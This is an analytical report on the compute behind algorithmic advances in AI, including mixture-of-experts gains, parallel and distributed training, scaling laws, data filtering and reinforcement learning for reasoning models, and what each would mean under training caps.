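Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with a twofold efficiency gain at every scale. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, thinks this estimate is too low. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute.

In the earlier of the two, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at the University of Warsaw. They fitted the prediction error L to the formula

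L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and G the number of pieces into which they split each standard expert. The other letters are fitted constants. With γ = 0.58, each doubling of G removes about a third of the term g/G^γ, so splitting helps less and less. Very small experts also make routing itself costly. With the best G for each budget, the formula gives a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10²⁵, though the second figure extrapolates far past their experiments.

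Researchers at DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, predicting that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at around a trillion parameters. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found that mixtures of experts need longer training before they outperform dense models, so a fixed dataset puts large ones at a disadvantage.

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They predict a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts per token. Putting other budgets into their fitted formula gives the following gains.

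| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.6 |
| 10²² | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 11.5 |

The experiments behind the formula went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the team tested the prediction with two larger models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Their prediction errors were almost equal, though the mixture of experts used a seventh of the computation. It averaged 45.5 on a set of tests, against 44.0 for the dense model, but did much worse on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with 35.7 against 48.0.

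At 10²⁰ FLOP, the two studies' estimates differ by more than a factor of four. Tian and colleagues point out that the Warsaw group used sparser models and kept the same training settings at every size, whereas Tian's group tuned the settings for each compute budget. The lower figures from Tian's group are the safer guide, since the group also checked one of them with a large run. Neither study includes the time chips spend exchanging data, so the saving in money or days is smaller than the saving in compute.

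In theory, the gain from adding experts could also stay roughly the same at every scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged.

Even if the gain does grow, a small lab would have noticed it, because eight H100s perform 10²⁰ FLOP in nine hours and a gain of 4.6 is large.

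### Dividing one model among many chips

The simplest way to train on several chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and after every step the chips average their adjustments. This stops working when the model no longer fits on one chip.

GPipe, which Google researchers published in 2018, places successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. While the first chip works on a batch, the others wait. GPipe therefore cuts the batch into m small pieces and sends them through one after another. With p chips, the share of time that each spends idle is

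(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight chips, this is 88% for a single piece and 18% for 32 pieces.

Nvidia's Megatron introduced tensor parallelism in 2019. It splits the work inside a layer. A feed-forward network computes f(XA)B, where X holds the tokens, A and B are parameter matrices, and f acts on each number separately. If one chip holds the first half of A's columns and of B's rows, and a second chip holds the rest, then

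f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip computes one term, and the chips need to communicate only to add the results. But they do this in every layer, so the links between them must be fast. The Nvidia team tested the method on 512 V100 GPUs, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters.

Microsoft's ZeRO removes the duplication in data parallelism, which normally stores 16 bytes per parameter on every chip: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's state. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore takes 120 gigabytes on each chip. If 64 chips divide the optimiser's state among themselves, each needs 31.4 gigabytes. If they divide everything, each needs 1.9 gigabytes and fetches the other parameters as required.

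Ring Attention divides a long text. Each chip keeps the queries for its own block of c tokens, and the chips pass keys and values around a ring. They merge the blocks with the same running totals as FlashAttention. For tokens of d numbers each, one block takes about 4dc² FLOP, and passing on its keys and values in 16-bit format means sending 4dc bytes. A chip that does F operations and sends B bytes per second never has to wait if

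4dc²/F ≥ 4dc/B, or c ≥ F/B

For A100s with links of 300 gigabytes per second, this means blocks of at least about 1,000 tokens.

Barnett's figures show how much hardware the developers of these methods used.

| Method | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 1.85 × 10²¹ | 16,189 | 16 |
| Megatron tensor parallelism | 7 × 10²² | 64,000 | 64 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 | 50 |
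| Ring Attention | 9.65 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 | 400 |

Hao Liu, Matei Zaharia and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley invented Ring Attention. They ran large tests on TPUs, which Google didn't sell at the time but lent to academics through its TPU Research Cloud. Without Google, the method would probably have gone untested at that scale.

### Why the type of cap matters for this work

At 40% utilisation, 400 H100s could repeat all the published Ring Attention training in about an hour and 40 minutes, which would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A lab limited to 10²¹ FLOP a month could rent the chips for an afternoon and stay within its limit. If the lab were instead limited to eight H100s, it could do the same number of operations in three and a half days, but it would learn nothing about how 400 chips behave together.

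Some of this work doesn't require many chips. Two are enough to check that tensor parallelism gives the right answer, and the condition for Ring Attention follows from simple algebra. But congested networks, slow machines and hardware failures become serious problems only with many chips, and engineers can't fully predict them from a small test.

Small labs would lose little by this, because they would have few uses for a better way to coordinate a thousand chips. They would still want some parallel training, since training a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. A method like ZeRO can split the model across eight H100s, using 15 gigabytes on each. A lab with one server could develop and test such a method at the size it needs, and the existing methods are already public.

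### Training across scattered clusters

The methods above assume fast links between chips, usually in one building. DiLoCo, published by Google DeepMind in 2023, allows slow ones. Each group of chips, called a worker, starts from the same parameters θ and trains alone for about 500 steps. The workers then compare the parameters they have reached, θ₁ to θₖ, and calculate the average change:

Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

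A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the workers resume training from there. In DeepMind's tests with eight workers, this method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit format. If workers exchanged a copy after every five-second step, each would need to send 4 gigabytes per second. Exchanging it once every 500 steps cuts that to 8 megabytes per second, which a good home internet connection can manage.

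DeepMind first tested DiLoCo on models with at most 400 million parameters. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training ran on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, across three continents. By the 6ND formula, it used 6 × 10²² FLOP. It took about six weeks and would have taken about seven months on a single server.

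DeepMind published two important follow-ups in 2025. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and compresses each number it sends to 4 bits, so the network never carries a large burst of data. The other study found that, when well tuned, DiLoCo improved faster with model size than ordinary data parallelism did.

A lab can do basic research on DiLoCo with a single server, whereas basic research on ZeRO needs a large cluster. The main uncertainty with DiLoCo is whether the model still learns well when workers rarely communicate, and the lab can test this by simulating the workers one after another.

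For the same reason, DiLoCo could help small labs get around a hardware cap. A hundred servers with eight H100s each could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, nearly half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. But the model learns less well as the number of workers grows, and every worker needs memory for a complete copy of the model, which limits the model to about 40 billion parameters on eight H100s with ordinary training. A mixture of experts reaches this limit sooner than a dense model that uses the same computation, because its inactive parameters take up memory too.

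Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could seriously challenge rules that limit the scale of training, and recommends studying how much compute it takes to develop such methods. A cap on each lab's hardware would have to forbid labs from pooling their clusters, but a cap on the FLOP in each training run would cover pooled training too, as long as inspectors could find all the servers involved.

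## Scaling laws and data selection, which took many training runs

With enough chips and the parallel training methods above, a lab can train a model of almost any size, but it still has to choose the size. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Researchers choose the size by training many smaller models and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They choose training data in a similar way, by training the same small model separately on several collections of text and comparing the results. The best-known experiments of both kinds used around 10²³ FLOP, but later work suggests that a careful group could have found the main results with far less.

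### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

The usual formula for a language model's prediction error, or loss, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it reads more text. Researchers have to estimate all five constants from experiments.

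Training takes C = 6ND, so a fixed budget means D = C/6N. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

The error is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are ½, so a lab with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text.

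*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that α = 0.348, β = 0.366, A = 482 and B = 2,085. The table applies these values to three ways of allocating roughly the compute used to train Gopher, a large 2021 DeepMind model.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
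| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The formula puts the best split at about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

A single training run gives the error for only one pair of N and D. To find the best model size for one compute budget, a lab has to train models of several sizes. To learn how the best size changes with compute, it has to repeat this at several budgets. Measuring the error at different points in one long run is a poor substitute for separate shorter runs. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, over the planned length of the run. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to be worse than one whose learning-rate schedule ends at that point.

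### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The error fell along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grew. The network's shape hardly mattered, and varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the error by only a few percent. The paper also introduced the 6ND approximation.

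Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. By their estimate, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote, and other developers acted accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

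DeepMind then repeated the exercise with larger models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths, then find the best model at each level of compute | 0.50 |
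| Fix nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, vary the size within each and find the lowest point of the curve | 0.49 |
| Fit the formula for L(N, D) to the final errors of all the runs | 0.46 |

All three imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the first two give about 20 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget. To test this, the team used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

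Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in using AdamW instead of Adam and in keeping a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In smaller models, these two changes together clearly improved results, so the new split can't account for all of Chinchilla's advantage. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the effect of the split better. At 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters according to Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion according to the first of DeepMind's methods. The team trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one performed better. Those two runs would take about a week on the eight-H100 server.

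Barnett's figure of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP for the Chinchilla paper must leave out the training of Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. The experiments used to find the scaling law therefore took less than a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, the model that confirmed it.

### The same law from much smaller experiments

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error falls along a power law as datasets grow, before OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on scaling laws. They worked at Baidu, a large Chinese company, and described their study as large-scale, so it is little evidence of what a small group could do.

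*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) is better evidence. Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT and three colleagues fitted the error as a joint function of model size and dataset size, for images and text. A fellowship and research grants supported the work. Rosenfeld's later *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how well these fits extrapolate to larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the MIT group's formula resembled their own.

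Finding the correct exponent was harder. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated why Kaplan's law was wrong. The group, from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected the method one step at a time.

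| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Also reducing the learning rate over each run's own length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The warm-up was so long that some small models reached their best size-to-data ratio before it ended. Correcting Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, made little difference.

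For the last row, Porian and colleagues used 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the scaling runs and 2.04 × 10²⁰ for tuning. The eight-H100 server could do both in about 31 hours. Together they used about 1/300 of Barnett's estimate for the DeepMind sweep. But when Porian and colleagues extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, which was 23,000 times their largest, they predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

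Porian and colleagues already knew the answer from DeepMind's larger study. A group running the same small experiments in 2020 could have made Kaplan's mistakes, with no larger study to check its results against. Porian and colleagues point out that each problem fades with scale: the last layer becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and settings need less careful tuning. The size of DeepMind's sweep therefore partly protected it from errors of method. A small lab would have had to find those errors by careful checking, or by testing its predictions at the largest size it could afford.

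Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the discrepancy almost without training anything. They worked at Microsoft Research and MIT. From the published sizes of DeepMind's models, they estimated the total number of parameters as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. In a network with N = 1 million, embeddings make up 83% of the total, but at 1.5 billion they make up only about 3.5%. Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to curves generated from the Chinchilla formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

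They checked this with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Even with four learning rates for each model, the main runs took only about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the server could do in less than a minute at its usual utilisation.

### Reusing other people's runs

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula without training any models. They took their data from a plot in the Chinchilla paper that shows each run as a dot, with the colour indicating the error. They extracted 240 of the dots from the image file and converted their positions and colours back into numbers.

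The published constants from DeepMind's third method were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods supported 20. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The stated uncertainty was also far too small, because a result that precise would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other two methods.

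Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, of the University of Toronto and Stanford, took this approach further in 2024 with what they called observational scaling laws. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures of ability explained most of the variation. Within a family of similar models, these measures rose steadily with training compute. They could then use scores on simpler tests to predict how larger models would do on harder tasks, including how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

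A small lab can do this kind of analysis on a laptop, but only if someone else has trained the models. If a cap stopped large runs, labs could still study the old ones but would have no new large models to compare.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

Training also depends on the learning rate, and in an ordinary network the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. Each output of a wider layer sums more terms, so changing every parameter by the same amount changes the output more. A learning rate that suits a small model can therefore make a large one unstable.

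Greg Yang and Edward Hu of Microsoft, with colleagues there and at OpenAI, published a solution called muP (maximal update parametrisation) in 2021. It rescales the starting parameters and learning rates so that a training step has a similar effect at any network width. With Adam, for example, muP divides the learning rate for the network's inner matrices by the factor by which the width grows. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.01/16, or about 0.0006.

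The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run. Training that GPT-3 model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, so tuning would take the eight-H100 server around three days.

Researchers still use the method. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) examines using a trained small model as the starting point for a larger one. Its experiments used learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text per step) that were tuned on small models and transferred with muP. Even so, the language-model experiments took roughly 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours on L40S GPUs, or seven to nine months on eight of them.

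### Larger sweeps and ways to shrink them

Developers keep running new sweeps because the best settings depend on the data and the training recipe, and because they rarely want the Chinchilla split of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this split gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Many companies train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

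Meta ran its own sweep for Llama 3, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.5 trillion tokens, and built one with 405 billion parameters. Barnett estimates that the sweep used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, equal to about eight months on the server but less than 0.2% of the compute for the run it was meant to plan. A lab whose largest possible run is 10²² FLOP could use 3.6% of that compute for a study like Porian's and get a scaling law usable for its own purposes.

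Some recent sweeps are much larger. Researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and their colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s to develop Step Law, a 2025 formula for the best learning rate and batch size, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). The same computation would take eight H800s about 14 years. A follow-up called Farseer, which replaces the Chinchilla formula with a more flexible one, used about 3 million H100-hours to train around 1,000 models.

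Much of this computation may be avoidable. Step Law's sweep tried five to ten batch sizes for each combination of model and data and used only the best one. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a formula that is also fitted to the worse ones. It gave almost the same rule with two batch sizes per combination and 28% of the training runs, but failed with one batch size.

Another way to save compute is to choose each run based on the results so far. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) start with small runs and use a statistical model to guess which settings are worth trying next. Their program gradually moves to larger budgets and fills in the missing results with predictions. Using 1% of the compute of a full sweep, it predicted errors at 10²⁹ FLOP that were on average within 1.6% of those from the complete data.

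The group, from several European universities and institutes, puts the saving at 10 to 100 times. If DeepMind's sweep had shrunk by the same factor, it would have taken the server between four days and five and a half weeks. But Jha and colleagues tested their program on existing sweeps, where they could look up every result. They say the real test would be a new large sweep.

### Choosing the training data

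Web text contains a lot of spam, duplicated pages and lists of links. To find out whether a filter helps, researchers train identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare their scores. As with scaling laws, this takes many runs, and researchers hope that results from small models carry over to large ones.

In 2024, Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and dozens of colleagues turned this into a standard test, DataComp-LM. Their group is the academic collaboration with Apple and the Toyota Research Institute in Barnett's catalogue. They supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text and set fixed training recipes for models of about 400 million to 7 billion parameters, so that only the data varied.

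The smallest recipe trains a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or under two hours on the eight-H100 server, so a researcher could compare a dozen filters in a day. Datasets that did well with small models mostly did well with larger ones too.

In its baseline experiments, the group found that a simple classifier worked better than more elaborate filters. It trained the classifier to recognise text resembling good answers to questions and explanations on Reddit, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered text, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute.

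Barnett estimates that DataComp-LM used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, of which about 1.1 × 10²³ went to training the final model. That training run showed how good the dataset was, but a small lab could have found the filter without it. Such a lab would have had more trouble storing and processing 240 trillion tokens, though that work requires ordinary processors and disks more than GPUs.

### Whether pre-training progress comes mostly from data

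In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the gains due to better data from those due to better models. They trained models with every combination of seven model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public datasets from the same period. For each compute budget, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, they looked for the best model size and then measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

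At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12 over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest recipe. A run of that size takes under an hour on the eight-H100 server, so a small lab could repeat the study.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In their compute figures, however, changing both data and model gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. Multiplying also gives far too high a total for the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined.

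Others had already suggested that data mattered more than the phrase "algorithmic progress" implies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data might account for most of the gains usually credited to software. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post, relays a similar argument by a blogger called Beren, though the poster later admitted misreading the evidence on data.

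The new experiment supports this view for small models, but its choice of benchmarks affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the web pages used in 2019. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English, and they expect coding tests to favour different data. One reader objected that they should have compared the models' perplexity instead, but that comparison would depend on the test text, since a model tends to have lower perplexity on text that resembles its training data.

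Patel and Han also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may gain more from training on all the text than from training many times on a small, carefully filtered set. Many model innovations made bigger training runs possible or stable, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures little or none of that benefit. Tuning was also limited, and Patel and Han say the true uncertainty in the model gains is larger than their error bars.

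Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, remarked that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find simply by trying filters and measuring the results. Such a search would suit a small lab, but it would eventually run out of improvements to find. Most of the datasets in the study are selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and a selection from a fixed archive can only get so much better. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which could provide more text to select from.

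## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and its low-cost replications

A model can also produce its own training text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Since late 2024, developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which work through hard problems at length before answering. Within weeks of the first full recipe's publication, small groups had repeated parts of it for between $30 and a few thousand dollars, all starting from models that others had spent far more to train.

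### How a model learns from checked answers

For each problem, the model writes several solutions, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. The checker gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used way of turning these rewards into training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath*. It judges each solution against the others for the same problem. If solution i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

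Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Solutions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To stop one lucky batch from changing the model too much, GRPO compares each solution's new probability with its old one. If ρ is the ratio of the two, training maximises the average of

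min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy of the model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a correct solution is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further benefit.

If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets at least one success in 57% of groups of eight, but one that solves it once in a thousand attempts gets a success in fewer than 1% of groups. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

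The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this saves memory but usually takes more samples per problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 gigabytes, plus 64 for the reference copy. That fits on eight H100s but leaves little room for generating long answers. PPO's second network would need another 512 gigabytes.

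### From prompting to verifiable rewards

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model solves more problems if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Eight examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, needs no training, but it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Wei's team also tested it on GPT-3, which anyone could rent from OpenAI, so a small group could have discovered the technique too.

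Two months later, Eric Zelikman of Stanford and colleagues there and at Google published STaR, which already contained most of the training loop used in later work. A model writes out its reasoning for many questions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat. When the model gets a question wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Trained this way, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size on a test of common sense but solved only 10.7% of GSM8K.

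In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgments of single steps in mathematical solutions and trained a model to predict them, an approach called process supervision. When used to select the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, this model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The work used a GPT-4 base model and a great deal of paid labour.

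GRPO took much less compute. Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, used 144,000 questions and had the model generate 64 solutions to each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. One pass through the questions, with every solution at full length, would take under 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generation, scoring and training. Eight H100s could do that in about twelve days at 10% utilisation, which is more realistic than 40% when a model spends most of its time generating text. Training the base model on 500 billion tokens of mathematics, code and other text had taken 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. The rewards still came from another trained model rather than a simple checker.

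OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and when the model reasoned for longer before answering. These results showed rivals that the approach worked, but OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute.

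In November, the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, published Tülu 3, which replaced the reward model with a program that checked mathematical answers and whether responses followed precise instructions. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from this work. The 8-billion-parameter version made small gains, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH.

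The table shows the compute behind the models that these groups started from, mostly from the 6ND formula.

| Idea | Main groups | Starting model | Compute already in it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| STaR | Stanford, Google | GPT-J, 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Process supervision | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | Over 2.1 × 10²² |
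| Verifiable rewards | Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 7 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ |

Judging by STaR's 10.7%, reinforcement learning for reasoning probably lacked a strong enough base model in 2022. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 base model of similar size to STaR's, scores 88% on GSM8K before any reinforcement learning, so a training loop has far more correct solutions to learn from.

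### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 and a description of its training in January 2025. It trained the simpler version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, though nobody had shown it how to check its own work.

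R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. It then collected 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the final version of o1.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) gives these costs, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

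| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran the two training stages on 512 H800s. Eight of these chips would take just over two years to complete the same 147,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, which would put the total compute between 2.6 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The upper end is close to Barnett's estimate for the Chinchilla sweep.

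The total's largest omission is the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The total also leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, and DeepSeek doesn't report how many GPU hours these took. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no real progress on the AIME. It then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It doesn't give the cost of these trials, or of its failed attempts to use process supervision and a search method from game-playing programs.

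DeepSeek-V3 wasn't independent of earlier reasoning work either. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that it had learned partly from an earlier version of R1 built on DeepSeek-V2.5, though this applies to the finished chat model rather than V3-Base. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

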